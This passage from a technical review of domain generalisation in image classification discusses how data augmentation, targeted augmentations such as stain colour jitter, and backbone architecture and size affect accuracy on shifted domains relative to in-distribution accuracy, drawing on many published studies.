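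Along one such path, the loss on ordinary validation text stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, with AdamW's model at 3.51 and Muon's at 3.48. The stable rank of a weight matrix, a measure of how evenly its strength is spread, rose steadily from 61 to 140. So models with very different internal structure can have almost the same ID loss, and in this case no barrier of high loss separates them. But Zhang and colleagues also construct a tiny network in which every path between the two kinds of solution crosses a region of higher loss.

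They then tested the intermediate models on different text, using a collection of stories for a pair trained on Wikipedia and Wikipedia for a pair trained on stories. In both cases the OOD loss along the path fell below the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. This is a weaker result than beating the better of the two original models. If the ends had losses of 5.0 and 4.6, a halfway model with a loss of 4.7 would improve on the average by 0.1 but still be worse than the original model at 4.6. Choosing the best point on the path also requires text from the new domain, so it is a form of oracle selection unless the team has another domain to validate on.

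## Data augmentation, general and targeted

On PACS, augmentation raised accuracy on sketches but hardly changed it on photographs, so its benefit depends on the new domain. Augmentation might help in two ways, and each would move a model differently relative to the trend line.

### Regularisation and resemblance

One way augmentation can help is by regularising the network. Training on a different crop of each photograph every time makes the photographs hard to memorise, so the network has to rely on features that many of them share. Those features should help it classify any new picture of a horse, whether or not the style has changed.

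Augmentation can also help by making the training images more like those in the new domain, so that the network trains on something close to the test data. This can raise OOD accuracy even if ID accuracy stays the same or falls.

In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, a linear classifier leaves the trend line only to the extent that its weights point along Δ, the direction in which the shift moves the class centres. An augmentation chosen without knowledge of Δ may improve the weights, but there is no reason to expect it to tilt them towards or away from Δ, so this kind of regularisation should move the classifier along the line. An augmentation that contains information about the shift breaks the assumption that the weights are independent of the shift, and can lift the classifier above the line.

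The earlier example with two measurements, the first strong but noisy and the second faint but clean, shows how large the second effect can be. The best linear classifier for clean data weights them in the ratio 1 to 10 and has an ID accuracy of 92.1%. If the shift adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both measurements, its OOD accuracy is 57.8%. If the team adds the same noise to the training data, the best ratio becomes about 5 to 1. ID accuracy then falls by 7.5 points to 84.6%, and OOD accuracy rises by 18.4 points to 76.2%.

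If OOD accuracy rises and ID accuracy doesn't, the model is above any upward-sloping line through its starting point, so we don't need to fit the line. If both rise, we have to compare the OOD gain with the gain the line predicts.

### General-purpose augmentation

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested four augmentations on several new kinds of shift, mostly with a ResNet-50. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random number close to 1. Style transfer repaints the training images in the style of artworks. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment, which the paper introduces, randomly alters the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes each training image through it.

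Three of their datasets allow a comparison of ID and OOD results. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A dataset of Google StreetView shopfronts has training images from North America and a test set from France. DeepFashion Remixed changes the size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion of clothing in photographs. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the same network without the augmentation. The clothing scores are mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several labels.

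| Augmentation | Renditions, ID | Renditions, OOD | Shopfronts, ID | Shopfronts, France | Clothing, ID | Clothing, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | −0.2 | +1.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Style transfer | −1.0 | +5.4 | −2.7 | −2.6 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| AugMix | +0.8 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| DeepAugment | +0.4 | +6.1 | −3.3 | −2.4 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | −0.1 | +10.7 | – | – | – | – |

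Style transfer and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix both pass the simple test on the renditions, since OOD accuracy rose while ID accuracy fell slightly. The combination raised OOD accuracy from 36.1% to 46.8%. AugMix alone is harder to judge because its gains were nearly the same as those from replacing the ResNet-50 with a larger network, ResNet-152, which added 1.1 points ID and 5.2 OOD. AugMix may therefore have done little more than move the model along the line relating ID and OOD accuracy.

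The pattern is different for the shopfronts and the clothing, where ID and OOD scores rose or fell together and the augmentations that most improved ID scores usually most improved OOD scores too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that for the clothing only ID performance seems to matter. Random erasure deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate occlusion, yet it improved the score on heavily occluded clothing by only 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for style transfer.

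A likely explanation is that all of these augmentations disturb texture. Renditions have unusual textures, so augmentation made the training images more like them in texture. French shopfronts, however, differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and adding speckle or repainting images does not reproduce those differences.

These results also qualify Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial corruptions is a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on artificially corrupted images also helped on these. The two findings are compatible because Taori and colleagues measured their weak correlation on the remade ImageNet test set. That set consists of ordinary photographs, so training on noise and blur could not help much there.

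Ranking methods by the ID–OOD gap, by contrast, would have wrongly put adversarial training first on the renditions. It reduced the gap the most, from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only by lowering ID accuracy by 17.2 points and OOD accuracy by 4.7.

### Stronger augmentation on DomainBed

If resemblance is what helps, stronger distortions might work better for an unknown domain because they cover a wider range of possible images. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The researchers used a pretrained ResNet-50, selected models on the training domains and repeated each experiment three times.

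Their baseline used only flips, crops and slight colour changes, and averaged 64.2% on the held-out domains. They then added operations such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes. AutoAugment uses a policy that an automatic search found for ordinary test data. RandAugment picks operations at random but needs its strength tuned. TrivialAugment picks one operation and its strength uniformly at random, and its "wider" version extends the range of strengths.

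| Augmentation | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 84.2 | 64.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| AutoAugment | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| TrivialAugment, wider | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| Wider, with rejection | 84.5 | 65.2 |
| Wider, with rejection and averaged weights | 85.6 | 67.0 |

Among the first four methods, the two with the higher OOD averages have the lower ID averages, but within each pair the order is the same on ID and OOD data. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues say the four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the two kinds of data, which their own averages only partly support.

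The differences are also tiny, and most of the OOD spread comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images. On that dataset, RandAugment had the highest ID accuracy of the four (91.2%) and the lowest OOD accuracy (44.7%, about three points below the baseline). Without it, the four OOD averages lie between 69.0% and 69.2%. These results are weak evidence that stronger augmentation raises OOD accuracy while lowering ID accuracy.

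The rejection step deals with distortions so extreme that the object is no longer recognisable. For each training image, the method makes a mild and a strong version and gives each a score:

(1 − λ) × (loss of the current network) − λ × (loss of a slowly updated average of that network)

It trains on the version with the higher score. A high first term means the image is still hard for the network, and a low second term means the steadier weight-averaged network still recognises it. Adding rejection to the wider augmentation raised accuracy by 0.5 points ID and 0.2 points OOD. Using the averaged weights as the final classifier, which isn't augmentation, added a further 1.8 points OOD.

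General augmentation usually helps in larger surveys, but their results differ on when. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On average, RandAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on both, especially OOD, and generally by more when there were few training images. This is what we would expect if augmentation acts as a regulariser, since a network can memorise a small training set more easily. The larger OOD gain is consistent with this explanation, because OOD accuracy rises faster than ID accuracy when the line relating them has a slope above 1. But Wiles and colleagues, who compared 19 methods on six datasets, found that hand-designed augmentations did poorly when the training set was reduced.

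Wiles and colleagues also tested RandAugment's operations one at a time. Inverting the colours helped on two sets of synthetic shapes and hurt on three other datasets, including the wildlife photographs. Changing the colours helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals. They conclude that an augmentation helps when it varies something that differs between the domains.

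Camelyon17 looks like an exception to that rule, because colour is one of the main differences between hospitals. The way the augmentation changes the colour explains this apparent exception.

### Sorting the features

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) sort image features into four types, according to whether each feature varies between domains and whether it helps to predict the label in new domains.

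| Varies between domains? | Predicts the label in new domains? | Example in wildlife photographs | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The animal | Keeps it |
| No | No | Which way the animal faces | Keeps it |
| Yes | Yes | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Keeps it |
| Yes | No | The particular trees behind the animal | Randomises it |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping, varies the features in the second row. Methods that try to make domains indistinguishable remove the features in both the third and fourth rows. This discards useful information, because a blurred shape is much more likely to be an African elephant if the photo was taken in a Kenyan savanna, and there are no wild African elephants in Guatemala.

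The features in the last row are harmful because there are few training domains. A network trained on photographs from only a few cameras can learn to associate two particular trees with zebras. Correcting this would take more cameras, not just more photographs from the same ones.

Gao and colleagues make the argument precise for linear regression. They assume unlimited data from each of D training domains, and p features that vary between domains. Let K be the expected extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all p of them. Then

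- without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least K(1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p;
- with generic augmentation, the same lower bound applies;
- with all domain-dependent features randomised, the extra error is exactly K, however many domains there are;
- with targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough.

Consider an example with 505 varying features, five of them useful, where the variance between domains is ten times the variance within them. With 300 training domains, the bounds imply that the extra error is at least 41% of K without augmentation and at most about 2.3% of K with targeted augmentation.

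Their simulations with limited data distinguish the two mechanisms described at the start of this section. With 5,000 training examples in total, generic augmentation reduced both ID and OOD error, as expected of a regulariser. Targeted augmentation reduced OOD error much further, but slightly raised ID error when there were few training domains, because memorising the trees helps with new photographs from the same cameras.

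### Stain colour in tissue slides

In Camelyon17, a network classifies small patches of tissue slides by whether they contain a tumour. Laboratories stain the tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The resulting tint differs slightly between hospitals. In the three training hospitals, tumour patches also differ in average colour from healthy ones, so a network can classify some patches correctly by learning a colour threshold, but that threshold doesn't work at a hospital whose slides have a different tint.

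The augmentation, called stain colour jitter, imitates a change in the staining. It works in three steps.

1. It takes the negative logarithm of each pixel's brightness. Stain absorbs light, so this number is roughly proportional to the amount of stain. A fixed matrix then separates the contributions of the different stains.
2. It multiplies the stain amounts by a random factor close to 1 and adds a small random offset.
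3. It converts the result back to ordinary colours.

If a dark pixel lets through 50% of the light and a pale one 90%, the negative logarithms of these fractions are 0.693 and 0.105. A random factor of 1.1 and an offset of zero change them to 0.762 and 0.116, so the pixels now let through 46.7% and 89.1%. The dark pixel has darkened by 3.3 percentage points and the pale one by 0.9, as if the laboratory had used 10% more stain. The cells keep their shapes, and nuclei stay darker than their surroundings.

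Ordinary colour jitter changes colours without regard to the chemistry of staining. It can produce colours that no laboratory would and reduce the contrast between nuclei and the surrounding tissue, which is probably why it lowered accuracy in the tests by Wiles and colleagues.

With a network trained from scratch, stain colour jitter raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%. RandAugment reached 75.3%. Stain jitter also reduced the standard deviation of OOD accuracy across 20 training runs, from about 12 points without augmentation to 4.

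ID accuracy also rose, from 89.3% to 96.7%, perhaps because stain jitter helped the network cope with colour variation among slides from the training hospitals. A probit line through the results for no augmentation and RandAugment would predict about 80% OOD accuracy at 96.7% ID, more than ten points below what stain jitter achieved. That is only a rough guide, since ID and OOD accuracy are barely related on this dataset.

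CLIP is a cleaner case. Fine-tuning it with stain jitter raised OOD accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, while ID accuracy went from 99.5% to 99.4%. The gain is small because CLIP's OOD accuracy was already high, but higher ID accuracy can't explain it.

### Wildlife cameras and bird calls

For the wildlife photographs in iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto an empty photograph from another camera that had recorded the same species, so the habitat stayed roughly the same. For bird calls, they built a dataset of 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the north-eastern United States. They turned the clips into spectrograms (pictures of pitch over time), pasted each call onto a background from the same region and varied the picture's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

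The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and gives every species equal weight.

| Augmentation | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | Bird calls, ID | Bird calls, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Best generic method by OOD score | 48.9 | 33.3 | 71.2 | 31.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto matching backgrounds | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

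iWildCam is the one dataset of the three with a published trend line. Generic augmentations moved models along it, and the targeted augmentation lifted them above it.

There is no such line for the bird calls, but two methods can be compared at nearly equal ID scores. Filtering out background noise gave 75.4% ID and 31.6% OOD, while pasting calls onto matching backgrounds gave 75.6% and 37.8%. ID performance can therefore explain almost none of the 6.2-point OOD difference.

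The "any background" row shows whether keeping the habitat helps. Ignoring the habitat lowered the OOD score by 1.8 points on the photographs and 4.1 on the bird calls. On the bird calls it also raised the ID score slightly, so a team choosing between the two versions by ID score would have picked the one that did worse OOD.

Some generic augmentations did worse than that, improving ID results but worsening OOD ones. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram, raised the ID score on bird calls by 1.4 points and lowered the OOD score by 5.0. Blending pairs of clips (MixUp) and varying only the colours each added about 4 points ID and lost 1 to 2 points OOD. The last two OOD drops could be noise, but the drop for SpecAugment is about three times its standard error.

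### Generated training images

Some changes to an image, such as turning a photograph of a horse into a cartoon, are too complex for a simple formula like a contrast adjustment, but a generative model can make them.

Wiles and colleagues trained CycleGAN, an image-translation model, to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and keep the rest. If nearly all the ellipses in the training data are blue, the translated copies add red ones, so colour no longer predicts shape. This was consistently the best of the 19 methods they compared under spurious correlation. It gave smaller gains when test images had attribute values that were rare or absent in training. It also needs labels for the attribute, so someone has to know which feature is misleading.

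In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image generator, to create versions of each training image in the style of each training domain, with prompts such as "a cat in painting style". They then trained a network in the ordinary way on the original and generated images. They followed DomainBed's procedure and selected models using data from the training domains.

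| Training data | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| With generated images in the training styles | 88.5 | 68.2 | 43.1 |
| With generated images in the test style as well | 89.5 | 70.8 | 44.8 |

The 3.0-point gain on PACS is larger than any that DomainBed's specialised algorithms achieved there. The DomainNet figures are less certain because generating more than four million images left Hemati and colleagues enough computing power for only one run with default settings.

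In the last row, the prompt describes the test domain, so the generated images are explicitly meant to resemble the test data. This is legitimate for a team that knows it will face sketches, but the result isn't comparable with those of methods that use no information about the new domain. The middle row also draws on outside knowledge, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of web images, which surely included sketches, and some of what it learned may reach the classifier through the generated images. These OOD scores alone also don't show whether the generated images raise accuracy relative to the trend line or only provide the ordinary benefit of more training data.

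### What the designer has to know

The same augmentation can move a model above the line on one shift and along it on another. DeepAugment combined with AugMix lifted a network above the line on renditions, but DeepAugment alone lowered ID and OOD accuracy together on French shopfronts. Flips, crops and random distortions mostly move models along the line, unless they happen to disturb the property that changes in the new domain. Texture is the best-documented example of such a property.

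To improve accuracy in new domains deliberately, the designer of an augmentation needs to know which property will change, that this property doesn't help to predict the label in new domains, and how to alter it without damaging the rest of the image. For the tissue slides, this meant knowing the chemistry of staining. For the wildlife photographs, it meant having an outline of each animal and a record of which species each camera had seen. Neither augmentation required training on images from the new hospital or the new cameras, although Gao and colleagues used images from a separate hospital and separate cameras to choose their settings.

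The team with the sketches is in a fairly good position because it knows that colour and most texture will disappear and outlines will remain. It could train on outline drawings made automatically from its photographs and paintings. But the conversion might also remove details the model needs to tell a horse from a dog, and ID accuracy may not show whether training on the drawings helps more than it hurts.

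Average accuracy on the new domain can also hide part of an augmentation's effect. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling very different OOD examples can produce a strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. An augmentation that seems to move a model along the line may therefore improve accuracy on some of the new images and reduce it on others.

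Removing every known shortcut does not guarantee success either. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) traces networks' reliance on spurious features to two kinds of imbalance in the training data. With statistical skew, gradient descent picks up a feature that predicts the label correctly for most examples and is slow to drop it. With geometric skew, using the feature for the majority and memorising the exceptions can be an easier solution than ignoring the feature. Both suggest balancing the classes and augmenting the data until the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

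In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance* (2022), Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset with no spurious correlations that they could think of between its interpretable factors. Classifiers trained on it still did worse on OOD data than on ID data. The paper didn't test a particular augmentation, and the researchers may have missed some correlations. But a network can also fail on sketches because it has never seen anything like them, and removing spurious correlations from the training photographs would not prevent this kind of failure.

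## Backbone architecture and size

Replacing a ResNet-50 with a stronger network added about eight points on PACS, far more than choosing among specialised algorithms did. But a new backbone usually changes four things at once: the architecture (how the layers work and connect), the number of weights, the pretraining recipe (such as the objective, the optimiser and the length of training) and the pretraining data.

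Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, report a large gain from changing a backbone's architecture, size and training data together. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 scored 62.7% with ERM and 64.7% with the best specialised algorithm, while a large vision transformer scored 87.4% with ERM. The transformer has about 12 times as many weights and was trained on ten times as many images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its architecture.

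### Architecture with the data held fixed

In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of architecture by comparing networks of similar size, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1.2 million images. They fine-tuned each network on photographs and tested it on images in other styles or, for the wildlife images, on images from new cameras.

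DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches of an image. Swin restricts attention to small windows. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. The table gives accuracy on the new domain.

| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Art (Office-Home) | Clip art (Office-Home) | Sketches (DomainNet) | Paintings of birds | New wildlife cameras |
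|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 70.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 27 | 67.4 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 74.0 |
| DeiT-S | 21 | 70.0 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| Swin-T | 27 | 71.3 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 74.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 38.5 | 46.1 | 74.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49 | 72.2 | 52.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 76.2 |
| Swin-S | 48 | 73.8 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 78.6 |

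The newer architectures usually beat the ResNets, but the best one depends on the shift. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 11.3 points on the bird paintings but by only 0.8 on sketches. ConvNeXt-T beat ResNet-50 by 5.9 points on sketches but trailed it by 4.2 on the bird paintings. A supplement by Kim and colleagues gives ResNet-50 42.3% on the bird paintings, which would put it level with ConvNeXt-T. Results varied as much among networks of about 86 million weights, where ConvNeXt beat Swin by 4.0 points on sketches but trailed it by 11.7 on the bird paintings.

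Kim and colleagues' results are some evidence against the claim that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy. After training on the same Office-Home photographs, Swin-T was 2.8 points more accurate than ResNet-101 on art but 3.0 points less accurate on clip art. The paper does not report accuracy on held-out photographs, but whichever model was more accurate on them was less accurate on one of the two new styles. Sampling error in each difference is about a point, so it is unlikely to explain the results alone, though another random seed might narrow the gaps.

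The pretraining recipe is a possible confounder, because the newer networks came with newer recipes. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) tested this by giving a ResNet-50 parts of DeiT-S's recipe. The best version's accuracy rose from 3.2% to 6.3% on ImageNet-A and from 8.3% to 10.8% on stylised images, but DeiT-S still did better on out-of-distribution data. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair because that test set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, but the results on stylised and corrupted images do not have this problem.

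Even if the training recipe does not explain the difference in robustness between transformers and convolutional networks, attention may not explain it either. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that larger image patches and wider convolutional filters (7×7 or 11×11 instead of 3×3) made several convolutional networks more robust to OOD data. Classifying a backbone only as a transformer or a convolutional network therefore leaves out design choices that affect robustness.

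*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) proves that a network is more robust when its architecture suits the relation between image and label that holds in every domain, and less robust when it suits a spurious correlation. This could explain why no architecture is best on every dataset, since the reliable relation might involve an object's outline in one dataset and a pattern of feathers in another.

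### The number of weights

With the pretraining data still fixed, larger networks did better on sketches within each family that Kim and colleagues tested. Increasing the size from about 27 to 86 million weights raised Swin's accuracy from 37.3% to 41.9% and ConvNeXt's from 41.2% to 45.9%. The gains were less regular on other test sets. On the wildlife photographs, Swin with 48 million weights beat Swin with 86 million by two percentage points.

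The broadest evidence on size comes from another study led by Naganuma. The team fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks, with 3 million to 600 million weights, on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and the tumour images. They chose settings using the training domains and tested on one held-out domain per dataset, which for PACS was paintings. OOD error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each doubling in size brought roughly the same improvement. At similar sizes, vision transformers and ConvNeXts tended to beat ResNets and EfficientNets, a family of small convolutional networks.

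The exceptions to this pattern were VGG, an old convolutional design, and MLP-Mixer, which passes information between patches through fully connected layers instead of attention. Both also have low ImageNet accuracy for their size. VGG-19 reaches 72.4% with 144 million weights, while ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% with 26 million. The large MLP-Mixer, with 208 million weights, reaches 72.1%, below the 76.6% of a version with 60 million. Extra weights seem to help under shift mainly when they make the network more accurate in general. This fits the finding from *CNS-Bench* that, within one family of vision transformers, larger models lost their OOD advantage after controlling for ID accuracy.

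A bigger network can also be less accurate when it has little data to learn from. *Few-Shot Classification in Unseen Domains by Episodic Meta-Learning Across Visual Domains* (2021) describes networks of stacked convolutional blocks that had to recognise classes from a few examples in domains absent from training. Networks with three or four blocks did best, and accuracy generally fell with more blocks. The deeper networks fitted the training domains more closely, which did not help on new ones.

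Naganuma and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped predictions by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 700 right, its calibration error is 20 points. On new domains, this error also fell almost linearly with the logarithm of network size.

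Larger networks may be better calibrated only because they are right more often. If two networks are both 95% confident in their predictions on sketches, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, the more accurate network's calibration error is 15 points lower, even though its confidence scores are no better at separating correct predictions from mistakes. Wenzel and colleagues also found that calibration on ID data did not predict calibration on OOD data, so a team can't assume that good calibration on ordinary test data will hold under domain shift.

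### The pretraining recipe

The pretraining method can affect accuracy under domain shift more than the architecture does. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some by self-supervision. On the three new styles in Office-Home, supervised pretraining gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, while three self-supervised methods gave 53.7% to 56.6%. The supervised DeiT-S was only 3.4 points better than the supervised ResNet-50. The advantage of labels was much smaller on DomainNet, where one self-supervised method slightly outscored supervised pretraining.

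Even among supervised training recipes, a higher ImageNet score does not always bring better accuracy on new domains. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned several ResNet-50s that had been pretrained on the same images with different recipes. The original recipe reaches 76.1% on ImageNet, while two newer ones, v2 and A1, reach 80.9% and 81.2%. After fine-tuning, the v2 networks consistently beat the originals on new domains, but networks pretrained with A1 and two related recipes often did worse than the originals.

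They suspect the loss function or the optimiser used to pretrain the A1 family. The optimiser is a plausible cause because Kumar and colleagues found that networks pretrained with AdamW performed badly when fine-tuned with SGD, which was the default fine-tuning optimiser here.

EfficientNets also did worse on new domains than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. Their components came from an automatic search to maximise that accuracy, and Naganuma and colleagues think that this overfitted them to ImageNet. But the EfficientNets and the A1 family follow the usual trend on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-A, and their weakness appears only after fine-tuning on another task.

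It is unclear whether these networks are an exception to accuracy on the line, because ImageNet accuracy is only a proxy for ID accuracy on the new task. If the A1 networks are also less accurate on held-out images in the PACS training styles, they may lie on the PACS trend line.

### How far ImageNet accuracy is a guide

On the standard benchmarks, a backbone's ImageNet accuracy is still a useful guide to its accuracy under domain shift. In *Back-to-Bones* (2022), Angarano, Martini and colleagues compared a wide range of backbones and found a clear linear correlation between accuracy on large single-domain datasets and accuracy in domain generalisation. With a strong backbone and good augmentation, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat recent specialised methods. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) also reports a correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution classification performance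 across pretrained networks. ConvNeXt, a version of Swin and CLIP's vision transformer performed best overall.

Angarano and colleagues also found that the newer backbones gave images of the same class more similar features while keeping the domains apart. This is further evidence that a network can classify both photographs and sketches without representing them similarly. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between domains in the features of strong backbones than in those of a ResNet-50, but they examined the features before fine-tuning.

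ImageNet accuracy is a less reliable guide on tasks that do not resemble ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They tested each network on new images from the same source as its training images, so they measured transfer after retraining rather than accuracy under domain shift. Their wildlife dataset includes images from new camera locations, but they used only those from familiar locations.

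Among networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.9 points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 on the wildlife photographs. On satellite images, diseased leaves, skin lesions and eye scans, the gain was half a point or less. Scores on the eye scans could still improve, since the winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a ResNet-50 with extra data, larger images and more augmentation reached 0.896. The larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with similar changes.

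Fang and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Miller and colleagues, although Fang and colleagues call it the opposite, because Miller and colleagues related ID and OOD accuracy on the same task. If a backbone with a better ImageNet score is no more accurate on eye scans from familiar clinics, the trend line gives no reason to expect a gain at a new clinic. Domain-generalisation benchmarks may hide this problem because, as Kim and colleagues note, Office-Home and DomainNet share many classes with ImageNet. The owner of the sketch classifier should therefore use ImageNet scores to shortlist backbones, then compare those backbones on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons.

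### Nine architectures and 172 pairs of datasets

How well such a comparison works depends on the shift. In their study of more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks, Wenzel and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy for each of their 172 dataset pairs and found four typical patterns:

- From clip art to sketches in DomainNet, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy.
- From sketches to photographs in PACS, the points formed a vertical line, because networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies.
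- From infographics to quick drawings in DomainNet, the points formed a horizontal line near zero, because every network failed on the drawings.
- Between two of the wildlife cameras in Terra Incognita, there was no clear relation.

The study never found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, but the strength of the relationship depended on the dataset. ID accuracy would have seemed to be all that mattered on clip art and sketches, but useless for choosing a model on the PACS pair. Other measures were just as inconsistent. Calibration, for example, correlated strongly and positively with OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita, but strongly and negatively on the satellite images.

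Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the architectures was largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. If the vertical pattern arose only because the ID test had become too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, generally strong architectures should still have performed best OOD.

Averaged over the tasks, ID error was the best single predictor of OOD error among the ID measures tested. Measures based on corrupted images and adversarial examples added little beyond ID error. Accuracy on another OOD dataset was a better predictor than ID error. The team with the sketches could therefore leave cartoons out of training and compare several backbones by their accuracy on cartoons. Results from DomainBed suggest some caution, however, because choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on a held-out domain gave lower accuracy on PACS than choosing them by ID accuracy.

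The study also gives average accuracies for the nine architectures. ResMLP and gMLP, like MLP-Mixer, do not use ordinary attention. The accuracies in the table are converted from the published error rates, and each OOD average has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

| Architecture | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 89.9 | 63.6 |
| Swin | 88.9 | 62.9 |
| ViT-B | 87.6 | 61.6 |
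| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 59.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| gMLP | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| ResMLP | 86.6 | 58.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 85.8 | 57.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 85.5 | 55.7 |

A straight line through these nine points accounts for about 90% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and no architecture is more than about 1.3 points from it. For example, DeiT beat ResNet-50 by 4.2 points OOD, and the line predicts 3.8 of those points from DeiT's higher ID accuracy. ViT-B and ResNet-50 differ by 2.2 points OOD at equal ID accuracy, but ViT-B was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet. So, on average, most of a better architecture's gain under shift comes with its higher ID accuracy. The averages can hide larger effects that cancel out, such as ConvNeXt's lead on sketches and its deficit on bird paintings.

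### Vision transformers at equal ID accuracy

Even two networks with the same architecture and ID accuracy can differ in accuracy under shift. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared small vision transformers with the same design, number of weights and training images, which came from 100 ImageNet classes. Some started from the weights of a "teacher" network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of those images. Others started from random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record where each patch gets its information.

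Ponnock measures "effective robustness" as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, rather than as distance above a trend line. This ratio can rise even when a network stays on the line. On the invented line used earlier, the ratio rises from 0.79 at 80% ID accuracy to 0.87 at 90%. It therefore compares networks fairly only when their ID accuracies are nearly equal.

Students that copied the teacher's attention were about as robust as those that started from the teacher's weights when both had the same ID accuracy. At about 88% ID accuracy, the gap between their ratios ranged from −0.3 to +0.5 points. When Ponnock let training run to the end of its schedule, the attention-copying students' ratios were 0.1 to 1.1 points lower. The gap was larger, at 1.8 to 5.8 points, when a rule stopped training once validation accuracy had levelled off, but those students also had lower ID accuracies, at 82.5%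 to 88.0% compared with about 89%.

Matching at a lower accuracy was much less reliable. At an ID accuracy of 82.5%, three students that had copied attention and differed only in their random seed had ratios from 43.7% to 48.0%, a spread that corresponds to roughly 3.5 points of OOD accuracy. With only one half-trained run of each architecture, a difference caused by chance or the stage of training could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

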